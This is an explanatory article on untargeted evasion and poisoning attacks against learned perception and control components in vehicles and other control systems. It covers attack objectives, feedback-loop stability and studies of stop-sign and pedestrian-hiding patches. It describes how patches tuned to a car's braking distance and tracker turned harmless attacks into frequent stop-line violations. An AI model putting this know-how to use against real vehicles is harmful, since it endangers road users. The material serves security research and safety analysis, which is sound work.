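# Untargeted poisoning and evasion attacks in safety-critical control and autonomy systems

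## What is an untargeted attack on a control system?

An untargeted attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate manipulation that succeeds if the system's output is wrong in any way. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces an outcome the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to mislabel a photograph of a dog. The attack is untargeted if any label except "dog" will do, and targeted if the label must be "parrot".

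A control system regulates a physical process or machine, called the plant, by measuring it and acting on it. Cars with automated driving, drones, industrial robots and chemical works all contain control systems, and many of these now include learned components, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. An arbitrary error in such a component can have physical effects, such as making a car brake on a motorway or fail to brake at a junction. The error can also have no effect, because the next camera frame corrects it or a second sensor contradicts it. An untargeted attacker, who has no particular outcome in mind, may therefore cause a crash or nothing at all, and much of the research on the subject is about which conditions lead to which result.

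### From a stop sign to the brakes

A car with automated driving is 60 metres from a stop sign. In the sensing stage, a camera records images many times a second, while radar and lidar (which uses laser pulses) measure distances to objects. In the perception stage, a neural network turns each image into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a confidence score. One entry should be "stop sign, 60 metres ahead". The planning stage computes a path and a speed that bring the car to rest at the line, and the control stage turns this plan into commands for the brakes and steering. The plant is the car itself, including its mass, its tyres and their grip on the road. As the car slows and moves forward, the sign looks larger in the next image, and the computation runs again on new measurements. This is a closed loop because each action changes what the controller senses next.

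Real designs vary. Many add a localisation module, which computes the car's position on a map. Some combine several kinds of sensor (multi-sensor fusion). Others are "end-to-end", meaning that a single network maps camera images directly to steering and braking commands without first producing a list of objects.

A missed stop sign is a model-level error, meaning a wrong output from one learned component. If the car then drives over the line, that is a system-level failure. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) define such a failure as the whole vehicle departing from its functional or safety requirements. They searched for studies that trace an attack from model-level error to system-level failure. A broad search returned 9,748 papers, of which 21 passed their filters on venue, topic and method.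 Many were excluded because they tested a network only on stored images, without running a real or simulated vehicle. Of the 21, 13 cover attacks on perception, 7 on end-to-end models and 1 on planning. None covers attacks on a learned localisation or low-level control module.

### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack manipulates the inputs to a learned component while the trained model is in use. A poisoning attack manipulates the training data, or the model updates that participants send during training. Manipulated updates are mostly a concern in federated learning, where many clients, such as a fleet of cars, train a shared model by sending updates to a central server.

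*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides poisoning into three forms. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model's predictions worse in general. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a particular input the attacker chose beforehand, but leaves it accurate on ordinary inputs. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a chosen trigger, which causes an error. In the best-known example of a backdoor, Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on images in which signs with a yellow sticker had false labels. The classifier then identified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

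A sticker on a stop sign can be used in either an evasion attack or a backdoor attack. In an evasion attack, the sticker's pattern exploits a weakness the model already has. In a backdoor attack, the sticker can be plain, because the attacker tampered with training to make the model misclassify signs that carry it.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, or develop an attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the real one.

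### The objectives in symbols

Write x for an input, y for the correct output and f for the trained model. The loss L(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the model's output departs from y, and training consists of adjusting the model until this number is small on the training examples. The attacker adds a change δ to the input. A perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, which one might measure as the largest change to any single pixel, or as the total change over the whole image. An untargeted evasion attack then solves this problem:

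maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong output t and solves another:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The untargeted objective moves the model's output away from the right answer in whatever direction is easiest, while the targeted objective moves it towards one chosen wrong answer. With k possible labels, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of k − 1 wrong labels and a targeted attacker with only one, so the smallest perturbation that causes any error is never larger than the smallest one that causes a chosen error. With only two labels, the two attacks are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

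Two methods are standard for both problems. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that changes the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the perturbation back within the budget. Other methods, such as DeepFool for untargeted attacks, fix the success condition and search for the smallest δ that meets it.

Many outputs in a control system are numbers, such as a steering angle, so an untargeted attack needs a threshold for what counts as wrong. A deviation of a hundredth of a degree is too small to matter. The loss is usually the squared difference between the output and the correct angle, and maximising it pushes the steering left or right, depending on which direction is easier to induce in the model. The loss is also a rather poor measure of harm. If a network labels a stop sign "billboard", 51% and 99% confidence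 give very different losses, but the car may well drive across the junction in both cases.

A poisoning attacker acts before the finished model exists. Let P be the poisoned data, and let f_P be the model that the victim obtains by training on the clean data together with P. Indiscriminate poisoning chooses P to maximise the average loss of f_P on clean inputs. Targeted poisoning chooses P to minimise L(f_P(x₀), t) for one selected input x₀ and one wrong output t. Both are bilevel problems, because to score a candidate P exactly, the attacker has to solve the victim's own training problem, which takes a lot of computation for large modern networks. Flipping the labels of some training examples takes much less computation, but Cinà and colleagues point out that it requires a high degree of control over the training data, and that many wrong labels may make the victim suspicious.

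### Where the official vocabulary puts untargeted attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a reference vocabulary for this field. In its current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks on predictive models by the security property that the attacker violates. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system's service. An integrity violation forces the system to perform wrongly, with predictions that suit the attacker. (A third class, privacy compromise, covers the theft of information and has little to do with control.)

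This scheme splits untargeted attacks between two categories. It classes indiscriminate poisoning as availability poisoning, on the reasoning that nobody can use a model that is wrong about everything. It classes untargeted evasion as an integrity attack, along with targeted evasion, targeted poisoning and backdoors. However, its general description of evasion, which refers to changing a classification to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", describes a targeted attack. Only the later account of white-box methods states that evasion can also be untargeted.

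The word "targeted" also means different things in evasion and poisoning. In evasion, it refers to the output, because the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives. In poisoning, it refers to the inputs, because the NIST glossary defines a targeted attack as one that changes the prediction on a small number of targeted samples. Suppose an attacker poisons a dataset so that a model labels the stop sign at one junction as anything except a stop sign. This is targeted poisoning under the NIST definition, but it is untargeted in the evasion sense because the attacker hasn't chosen a particular wrong label.

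Two kinds of availability attack directly affect machines. Energy-latency attacks feed a model inputs that make it slow or power-hungry. In a moving car, a late answer may be as bad as a wrong one. The other kind targets industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation because the plant's behaviour drifts over the years. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector learns to miss real attacks. They classify this as availability poisoning, although the attacker has a fairly specific goal.

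### Untargeted at which level?

An attack on a vehicle can be targeted or untargeted at two levels, the model's output and the vehicle's behaviour, so Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify each attack twice. An error-specific attack needs one particular wrong output from the model, such as reading a speed limit of 60 as 90, while an error-generic attack accepts any wrong output. A failure-specific attack aims to cause one particular vehicle behaviour, such as sudden braking, while a failure-generic attack accepts any system-level failure. A third pair of terms, attack-specific and attack-generic, describes only the range of objects the attacker can use (traffic signs alone, or anything at the roadside).

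The two classifications combine into four cases. The examples below follow the ratings in the first version of their taxonomy.

| | Any failure of the vehicle will do (failure-generic) | The attacker wants one failure (failure-specific) |
|---|---|---|
| **Any model error will do (error-generic)** | Changes to the camera image fill the object list with false boxes and slow the tracking software; the car misbehaves, often by hitting another car | A printed patch beside the road disturbs the steering output of an end-to-end network; the aim is that the car drives into the patch |
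| **The attacker wants one model error (error-specific)** | Lidar perception reads a small object at the roadside as a vehicle; the car stops or changes lane | Lane detection reads painted dots as a lane marking; the car follows them into the opposite lane |

The top left case is untargeted in every sense, and the bottom right case is targeted in every sense. For the other two, the word "untargeted" can mislead on its own. The roadside lidar object has to deceive the network in a precise way, but Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues group it with the untargeted attacks because the attacker didn't choose what the car would do next. They put five of the 21 papers in that group.

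An attack that is untargeted at the level of the network can still have a nearly predictable result on the road. A classifier might give the stop sign any of several dozen wrong labels, but the planner has far fewer responses. "Speed limit 60", "billboard" and "no object" may all lead to the car not stopping. Steering errors are less predictable because an arbitrary error might send the car either way, and what lies on each side of the road may be very different.

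In most of the 21 papers, the attacker has white-box knowledge of the network but sees the rest of the vehicle only as a black box. The attacker can therefore determine the network's error with some precision, but has much less influence over how that error affects planning, control and the plant.

### Making an object disappear

The most common attack on perception is neither clearly targeted nor clearly untargeted. It is meant to keep an object, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian, out of the perception network's list of detected objects. An image classifier gives one label per picture, but an object detector gives a list, which can be wrong in many ways.

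The attacks differ in which lists count as success. A fully untargeted attack succeeds with any list that differs from the truth, including one that reports the stop sign correctly but adds a pedestrian who is not there. A targeted attack that aims to turn the stop sign into a speed limit sign succeeds only with a list that contains that substitution. A hiding attack succeeds with any list that lacks the stop sign, whether the network calls the sign a billboard, puts its box in the wrong place or reports nothing at all. The objective of a hiding attack therefore has the form of the untargeted formula above, with y narrowed from the whole scene to one object in it.

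An attack that makes a detector miss an object can reasonably be called targeted or untargeted. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues rate an attack with patches on stop signs and pedestrians' shirts as error-specific and failure-specific, presumably because a missed detection is a specific error with a predictable result. A researcher from image classification would more naturally call the attack untargeted. When Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues later sort papers into targeted and untargeted groups, they count a traffic cone shaped to escape both camera and lidar as targeted but put the stop-sign patches in neither group. This inconsistency may be an editing slip, but error specificity was also among the categories on which the reviewers disagreed most at first, and they held weekly meetings to settle such cases.

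An attack on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, is even harder to classify as targeted or untargeted. Guo and colleagues put an adversarial patch on the back of a leading vehicle, and the following car either failed to detect that vehicle or overestimated its distance. These are different model-level errors, but both reduce the gap between the two vehicles.

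An attack's reported success rate depends on what the attack is called, because the rate is the share of trials that meet the attacker's criterion. A trial that produces the phantom pedestrian beside a correctly detected stop sign is a success under the untargeted criterion but a failure under the hiding criterion. The same percentage in two papers can therefore measure different outcomes.

### Jamming, blinding and ordinary faults

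Jamming overwhelms a receiver, such as a radar or a satellite-positioning unit, with noise. Sensor blinding floods a camera or lidar with light until it records nothing useful. Both are untargeted attacks in the everyday sense and can endanger a vehicle, but they would work just as well against software with no learned model, because they stop the information from reaching the software. Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as covering attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of learned systems. They treat break-ins to the computers running a model as a matter for conventional cybersecurity, and they exclude inaccuracy caused by flawed design without an attacker.

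Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They discarded papers in which an attacker makes the sensor hardware malfunction, and they regard studies of failure in bad weather as functional testing. The distinction does not depend on the attacker's equipment, since lasers can be used in attacks of either kind. Their 21 papers include one in which a laser adds a coloured stripe to a camera's image, so that the network misreads a traffic light, and another in which laser pulses create false lidar points that the network reports as an obstacle. A workable but imprecise test is whether a better model could have given the right answer from the same sensor data, which would be impossible with a blinded camera.

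Ordinary faults can produce the same wrong outputs as an attack. Dirt on a lens may hide a stop sign, and a careless annotator may mislabel training images much as a poisoner would. But faults happen by chance, while an attacker searches for the worst change that the budget permits. Random faults are therefore a useful baseline in experiments. If random noise does as much damage as an optimised perturbation of the same size, the vehicle is fragile to disturbance in general and the optimisation has added little.

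## When does an arbitrary error become dangerous in a control loop?

A feedback loop can shrink an error or let it grow, and a model with a single changing number is enough to show both. Picture a machine that keeps a pole upright by moving its base. Let x(t) be the pole's tilt in degrees at time step t, with 0 as upright, and let u(t) be the command to the motor. The plant obeys

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t).

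The number a describes what the tilt does when the motor does nothing. With a = 1.1 the tilt grows by 10% every step, so the plant is unstable. With a = 0.9 it shrinks by 10% every step, more like a pole that hangs downwards. The number b is the strength of the motor's effect. The controller multiplies the measured tilt by a fixed number k, the gain, and the measurement contains an error e(t), which an attacker may have caused:

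u(t) = k·(x(t) + e(t)).

A real pole also has a speed of tilt, which this model leaves out.

### How far a bounded error can push a stable loop

Putting the second equation into the first gives

x(t+1) = (a + bk)·x(t) + bk·e(t).

Write m for a + bk. Each step multiplies the old tilt by m and adds bk times the latest error, so after t steps

x(t) = mᵗ·x(0) + bk·[e(t−1) + m·e(t−2) + m²·e(t−3) + …].

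The loop is stable if |m| is below 1. The starting tilt then fades away, and each past error counts for less as time goes on. If no error is larger than |e|max, the bracket can't exceed |e|max·(1 + |m| + |m|² + …), which equals |e|max / (1 − |m|). The lasting deviation is therefore at most

|bk|·|e|max / (1 − |a + bk|).

Take a = 1.1, b = 1 and errors of at most 0.1 degrees. A firm controller with k = −0.6 has m = 0.5 and a bound of 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.12 degrees. A gentle controller with k = −0.15 has m = 0.95 and a bound of 0.15 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 0.30 degrees. How close the tilt comes to the bound depends on the pattern of the errors:

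| Sensor error | Firm controller (k = −0.6) | Gentle controller (k = −0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for a single step | Tilt of 0.06, which halves every step | Tilt of 0.015, which takes about 14 steps to halve |
| 0.1 or −0.1 at random, every step | Typical tilt of about 0.07 | Typical tilt of about 0.05 |
| 0.1 at every step | Settles 0.12 off | Settles 0.30 off |

The gentle controller reacts less to one bad reading, but it corrects so slowly that a constant error builds up to more than twice the deviation. Any gain between −2.1 and −0.1 keeps this loop stable. Poisoned data could push a learned gain outside that range, and the tilt would then grow even without sensor error.

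The e in the bound is the error that reaches the controller, which may be far larger than the attacker's change to the input. A perturbation too faint for a person to notice might make a perception network misplace a car by several metres. A tight perturbation budget on pixels therefore gives little information about |e|max unless the network's sensitivity to input changes also has a known bound.

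### Errors that persist or fall into a rhythm

Random errors do less damage than constant ones of the same size because they partly cancel. With the gentle controller, the typical deviation under random errors is about a sixth of the worst case. Engineers who test a loop with random noise may therefore overestimate its safety against an attacker or a sensor stuck at a wrong value.

An error that alternates in sign can do more harm than a constant one. A very aggressive controller with k = −2.05 overshoots at every correction (m = −0.95). A constant error of 0.1 leaves its pole only about 0.1 degrees off. If an error of the same size changes sign at every step, in time with the overshoot, the deviation builds up to 4.1 degrees, provided the motor is strong enough to follow the commands.

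A 2008 aircraft accident shows how much the timing of an error can matter. It involved a fault in conventional equipment, with no attacker or learned model. The Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 had three independent readings of its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If one of the two main readings deviated from the others, the flight computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for isolated spikes. But ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that one faulty unit sent spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

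The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. That record is very reassuring about chance faults but less so about deliberate attacks. The pilots recovered the aircraft and returned it to its cruising height. The injuries came from the violent movement, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling.

An error with a mild effect at each moment can also add up if it persists. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) describes a phantom object that a tracking program reported ahead of a car for 19 seconds. At each instant, avoiding the phantom required gentle to moderate braking of 0.2 to 1.6 m/s². Over the 19 seconds, the average braking demand adds up to 7.2 m/s of unnecessary slowing, for a car travelling at only about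 8 m/s. This is a calculation on recorded data, and no car actually braked.

### States beyond recovery

So far the motor could push with unlimited force. Now suppose u must stay between −1 and 1, a limit engineers call actuator saturation. From a positive tilt x, the strongest possible correction leads to 1.1x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 10. At 10 degrees the motor can hold the pole but not raise it. Beyond 10 the tilt grows whatever the controller does. This boundary depends only on the plant and the motor, so better software can't move it.

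Suppose an attack sets the controller's output to zero (u = 0) when the tilt is 1 degree. Whether the pole falls then depends only on how long the attack lasts. After 10 steps the tilt is about 2.6 degrees, and the firm controller, once it is working again, needs 3 steps to bring it back below 1. After 24 steps the tilt is about 9.8 degrees and recovery takes 43 steps. After 25 steps it is about 10.8 degrees, and the pole will fall even if the controller resumes.

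A wrong command tips the pole faster than a missing one. If the attack holds the motor at full strength in the wrong direction, a 1-degree tilt grows past 10 degrees in 7 steps. A false sensor reading can also topple the pole. If the pole starts upright, a constant error must exceed about 8.3 degrees to topple it under the firm controller and about 3.3 degrees under the gentle one, and no sequence of smaller errors can do so.

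In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Gunter Stein stressed that feedback with limited actuators can stabilise an unstable machine only if it starts close enough to the intended state. The printed version, Stein (2003), describes the X-29, an experimental aircraft whose pitch deviations grew at a rate of up to 6 per second without control. At that rate, a deviation doubles about every 0.12 seconds and grows roughly twentyfold in half a second. Stein also discusses a prototype of the unstable Gripen fighter that crashed on landing in 1989. Relying on press reports because the official conclusions weren't yet out, he attributes the crash to control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces could not move fast enough.

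Saturation also matters inside the recoverable region, as the 43-step recovery shows. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical analysis of attacks on steering, reports that in cars, too, small, prolonged inputs can accumulate into large deviations, and saturation may delay recovery after the attack ends.

Control theorists have studied interruptions more generally, mostly for attacks that block signals between sensor, controller and actuator. *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2014) argues that no controller can guarantee stability without a limit on how long interruptions last, since the plant may be unstable on its own. *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017) uses limits on both how often interruptions begin and the fraction of time they occupy.

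Each interrupted step multiplies the pole's tilt by 1.1 and each normal step multiplies it by m, so whether the tilt shrinks depends on m and on the fraction of steps interrupted. If the motor never saturates, the tilt still shrinks on average with up to about 88% of steps interrupted under the firm controller and up to about 35% under the gentle one. If the motor can saturate, a single long interruption can topple the pole even when the overall fraction of interrupted steps is well below these limits.

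An attacker can do much less to a plant that is stable on its own. With a = 0.9 and the same motor, an attacker can bring the tilt only to 10 degrees, however long they hold the command at its limit, and the tilt returns towards zero when the attack ends. *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues, 2022) restates a related theorem for linear plants. Under that theorem, false sensor data that a standard alarm fails to detect can drive the controller's estimate arbitrarily far from the truth only if the plant is unstable and the attacker controls the sensors that would reveal the instability. Bounded errors can still do harm. A car that drifts two metres sideways and then returns has been stable throughout, but it may have hit a lorry during the drift.

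### Margin, timing and delay

Whether a deviation of 0.30 is dangerous depends on how close the system normally comes to an unsafe state. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) defines a system's safety margin as the shortest distance between the states it can reach and the unsafe states. It measures an attack's effect by dividing the margin under attack by the normal margin, so a ratio of 1 means no loss of safety. Suppose the pole normally stays upright and any tilt beyond 1 degree is unsafe. A constant sensor error of 0.1 leaves a ratio of 0.88 with the firm controller and 0.70 with the gentle one. If the limit is 0.2 degrees, the firm controller's ratio falls to 0.40, and the gentle controller lets the pole tilt past the limit.

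The direction of an error matters for the same reason. *AirPlayground* (2026), a benchmark for learned aerial navigation, sorts prediction errors near obstacles by whether they reduced or increased the clearance. The average prediction error was similar in both groups, but the aircraft hit the obstacle in 37.2% of cases where the error reduced the clearance and 13.1% where it increased it. These were ordinary mistakes not caused by an attacker, and the figures show only an association, but they suggest that the average size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences.

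The timing of an error matters because the safety margin changes from moment to moment. If the controller stops sending commands when the pole is tilted 0.1 degrees, the pole takes 49 steps to tilt too far to recover. From 5 degrees, it takes 8. *A Formal Approach to Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2016) points out that some physical states are more vulnerable than others, for example when the variable under attack is at a peak. An untargeted attacker who acts at random will usually miss such moments, though some attacks on learned policies are timed to exploit them.

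Delay can be dangerous even if every measurement is correct. If the firm controller acts on readings that are two steps old, its corrections arrive too late and the pole swings back and forth in slowly growing arcs. The gentle controller stays stable with readings up to seven steps old. Attacks that slow a model down are therefore worst for a controller that reacts strongly. That controller also tolerates a constant sensor error best, so a designer has to trade tolerance of delay against tolerance of sensor error.

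### Machines that can stop and machines that can't

A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 2.3 seconds and 16 metres. Once it has stopped, a wrong steering angle no longer moves it anywhere. A safe stop relies on the fact that errors mostly don't accumulate when the car is stationary. It works only if something detects the error before the safety margin runs out. Where the car stops also matters, because a stationary car in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing is still in danger.

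An aeroplane in flight has no such resting state, because it needs speed to stay up, so its designers have to keep it under control until it lands, whatever has failed. The urgency depends on the aircraft and the phase of flight. The Airbus A320 is stable without its computers, and Stein notes that if the electronic controls fail, it can continue to cruise and descend with the help of a simple mechanical system. He adds that a complete loss of control just before touchdown in an automatic landing could well be catastrophic. In aircraft like the X-29, he says, a pilot who loses the controls must eject or die.

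### One error shared by a whole fleet

Suppose 6,000 automated cars each have a dangerous failure on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about six cars fail on a typical day, and more than 15 fail on only about one day in 2,000. If the failures instead have a common cause that affects every car on one day in a thousand, the long-run average is still six a day, but all 6,000 cars fail on the same day. Tow trucks, ambulances and human operators who can handle 15 failures would be overwhelmed by 6,000, and the failing cars may also get in one another's way.

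Cars that run the same model share its weaknesses, so a perturbation that works on one may work on all of them. A poisoned update reaches every car that installs it, and an attacker can choose when to carry out either attack.

A weakness shared by many A320-family aircraft came to light in 2025, again in conventional software and with no attacker. On 30 October a JetBlue flight pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected it after four to five seconds, according to SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) reports 15 injuries. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might have corrupted flight-control data, and EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, traces the susceptibility to a software update. Clyde & Co also report that about 6,000 aircraft, more than half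 of the A320 family in service, needed an urgent fix.

That recall followed only one known upset, because the whole fleet shared the weakness but the trigger was rare and local. Most of the disruption came from the remedy. In an attack, the trigger may be as easy to copy as the software, and quickly reverting to the previous version helps only if that version doesn't have the same weakness.

Shared errors also weaken the redundancy inside one machine. In a set of three computers, two can outvote one that fails on its own, but if all three run the same flawed program, they may all give the same wrong answer. Engineers call these shared flaws "generic faults", and Stein points out that voting between identical channels can't detect them. Overlapping recoveries are a further problem for connected machines. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical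 Systems* (2025) simulates a simultaneous attack on three linked subsystems. Two had recovery times of about 0.012 seconds, but the third, with a recovery time of 0.14 seconds, failed to recover, and the average temperature of the whole system fell below its safe limit.

### Why "any error is harmful" is false

An image classifier that sorts stored photographs has no dynamics. Its output depends only on the current photograph, and a mistake doesn't change the next one. Khazraei and colleagues observe that most research on adversarial examples assumes a system without dynamics and therefore considers a bounded perturbation at a single instant. If the whole task is to label photographs, every wrong label is a failure, so the error rate measures the damage reasonably well.

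The same reasoning fails in a control loop because a wrong output is only an input to a physical process. In the pole example, an attacker can corrupt every reading either controller receives, indefinitely and in any pattern, and the pole won't fall as long as the errors stay at 0.1 degrees. The attack would still have a 100% success rate under the untargeted criterion with a threshold of, for example, 0.05 degrees.

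Kaul and colleagues calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each perception error in two public driving datasets, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they used to define a critical error. For instance, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane requires much less braking or steering than missing one 10 metres straight ahead. The percentages depend on the thresholds, the errors were natural ones rather than an attacker's worst case, and the researchers say their method doesn't replace closed-loop testing.

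But feedback doesn't always absorb an arbitrary error. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated cars whose perception lost sight of the vehicle ahead. On motorways, detection gaps of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. This figure should be treated with caution because the preprint doesn't name its simulator and its baseline figures are hard to reconcile. Emergency braking was set to begin 1.2 seconds before a collision and occurred in 6.1% of normal runs, yet the shortest recorded time to collision was 1.6 seconds. Still, a fast car close behind another could plausibly have less than half a second to spare.

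An untargeted attacker can cause harm without knowing which errors are dangerous. The patch that Guo and colleagues put on a leading vehicle stays in view for as long as the car behind follows it, so the errors it causes may well persist, and they occur when another vehicle is close. A perturbation recomputed for each camera frame can cause a wider range of errors, but if it only maximises the loss, it may push the steering left in one frame and right in the next, and the car's inertia will average out much of the effect.

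## Do errors in a car's perception lead to crashes?

Errors in a car's perception sometimes lead to crashes, but the share of camera frames that a perception network gets wrong poorly predicts how often they do. The clearest demonstration uses the stop sign from the first section. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested patches that made detectors miss a stop sign in up to 71.2% of frames, yet the simulated car never ran the sign. When they redesigned the patches, most of the cars drove over the stop line. Their study and most of the others below date from before 2025 and use detectors from 2015 to 2020, so the percentages are partly out of date, but the mechanisms behind them probably still apply. This section covers only evasion attacks, because poisoned driving models raise separate questions.

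### Why the cars still stopped

Wang and colleagues took the most effective published hiding attack for each of four object detectors (YOLO v2, YOLO v3, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN) and added a second attack on YOLO v3. They printed full-size signs with the attack patches and filmed them with a phone along a driver's line of approach, from 45 metres away to 4. They ran the detectors on at least 400 frames from each of nine distance ranges to measure the miss rate in each.

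A driving simulator reproduced these miss rates. In every frame it supplied a correct detection of the sign, and a program deleted the detection at random with the probability measured for the car's distance from the sign. The rest of the system was conventional, with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo, and standard controllers for speed and steering. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, from different starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

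On average over the car's whole approach to the sign, the attacks made the detectors miss it in 5.2% (Faster R-CNN) to 71.2% (YOLO v2) of frames. But at speeds where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign, the violation rate was 0% for all five attacks.

The cars stopped because of the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame and keeps an object on its list when the detector briefly misses it. In Autoware, another open-source driving system, three detections in a row create an entry and five misses in a row delete it. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks on YOLO v3, most of the misses occurred when the sign was more than 20 metres away. At 15 to 20 metres, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had it on the list before the car had to brake.

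The 71.2% figure also overstates the patch's effect. It is an unweighted average over the nine distance ranges, and YOLO v2 couldn't detect even an unpatched sign beyond 20 metres. An unpatched sign would score about 66% by the same measure.

### Patches designed around the braking distance

The earlier attacks gave equal weight to every apparent size of the sign. On a real approach, the sign looks small most of the way, and a miss in the last few metres makes no difference because the car can no longer stop. Wang and colleagues optimised new patches for the sizes that occur on a real approach, and for the stretch from where the detector first detects the sign to the last point where the car can brake in time. Each cell in the table gives the result for the old patch, then the new one.

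| Detector | Frames missed, whole approach | Frames missed, critical stretch | Runs in which the car passed the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 40%; 30 mph: 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 25 mph: 0% → 10%; 30 mph: 0% → 80%; 35 mph: 0% → 100% |

The blanks at higher speeds mark cases where the car sometimes failed to stop even for an ordinary sign. The 10% result for YOLO v5 at 25 mph required a further change to the patch.

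Violations rose from zero to about 70% on average, while missed frames over the whole approach rose by only about 18 percentage points. Like the old patches, the new ones don't need to produce a particular wrong label, and "billboard" would still work. They do better because they are designed with knowledge of the car's brakes and tracker. An attacker may therefore achieve nothing by maximising the number of wrong frames, but may succeed nearly every time by knowing roughly where the car must start braking.

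### How far the zero can be trusted

Deleting detections at random favours the tracker because it rarely produces long runs of misses. If each frame independently has a 60% chance of a miss, the probability that ten given frames in a row are all misses is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. On a real road, the light and viewing angle change slowly, so a patch that works in one frame will often work in the next. The same 60% miss rate could then include many runs of ten misses.

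One attack on YOLO v3 hid the sign in 9.6% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. If these misses are scattered at random, they almost never delete an entry in the tracker. If they were instead concentrated in one approach out of ten, the car on that approach could reach its braking distance without the sign in its tracker, and ten test runs would have a 35% chance of including no such approach. Clustering would also lengthen the runs of successful detections, which help the tracker, so it might not always raise the violation rate. The redesigned patches were tested with the same random deletion, so their results have the same uncertainty.

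The zero rate also depended on how hard the car braked. Wang and colleagues reran the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three sets of tracker settings and two braking strengths. When the car braked at 6 m/s², it never passed the line. At 3.4 m/s², it did so fairly often, including in half of the runs with Autoware's settings. The average over all six combinations was 18%. The attack may not have caused all of these failures, because a car braking at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLO v5 detected even an ordinary sign in only about a quarter of frames. The study gives no results for unattacked cars under these settings.

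Attacks that hid pedestrians caused failures much more often than attacks on stop signs. A T-shirt with a printed pattern, again an existing attack, hid its wearer from the detectors and led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs before any redesign. Cars using YOLO v3 or YOLO v5 avoided every collision at 25 mph, while those using YOLO v2 hit the pedestrian in every run at 30 and 35 mph. The shirt caused more missed detections than the sign patches at 15 to 20 metres, near the braking distance for 30 mph. The study again gives no baseline without the attack. The claim that earlier attacks "cannot achieve any system-level effects" therefore holds for stop signs under the study's main settings, but should not be extended to object hiding in general.

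### Tests on cars that people can buy

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three hiding attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They had only black-box access to the cars and prepared the stickers on public detectors. They tried 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign type and car, three times each. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, the attack succeeded every time.

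The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers report an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. The published rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. One of the two successes came from a method with a reported transfer rate of 18.9%, while the method with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car.

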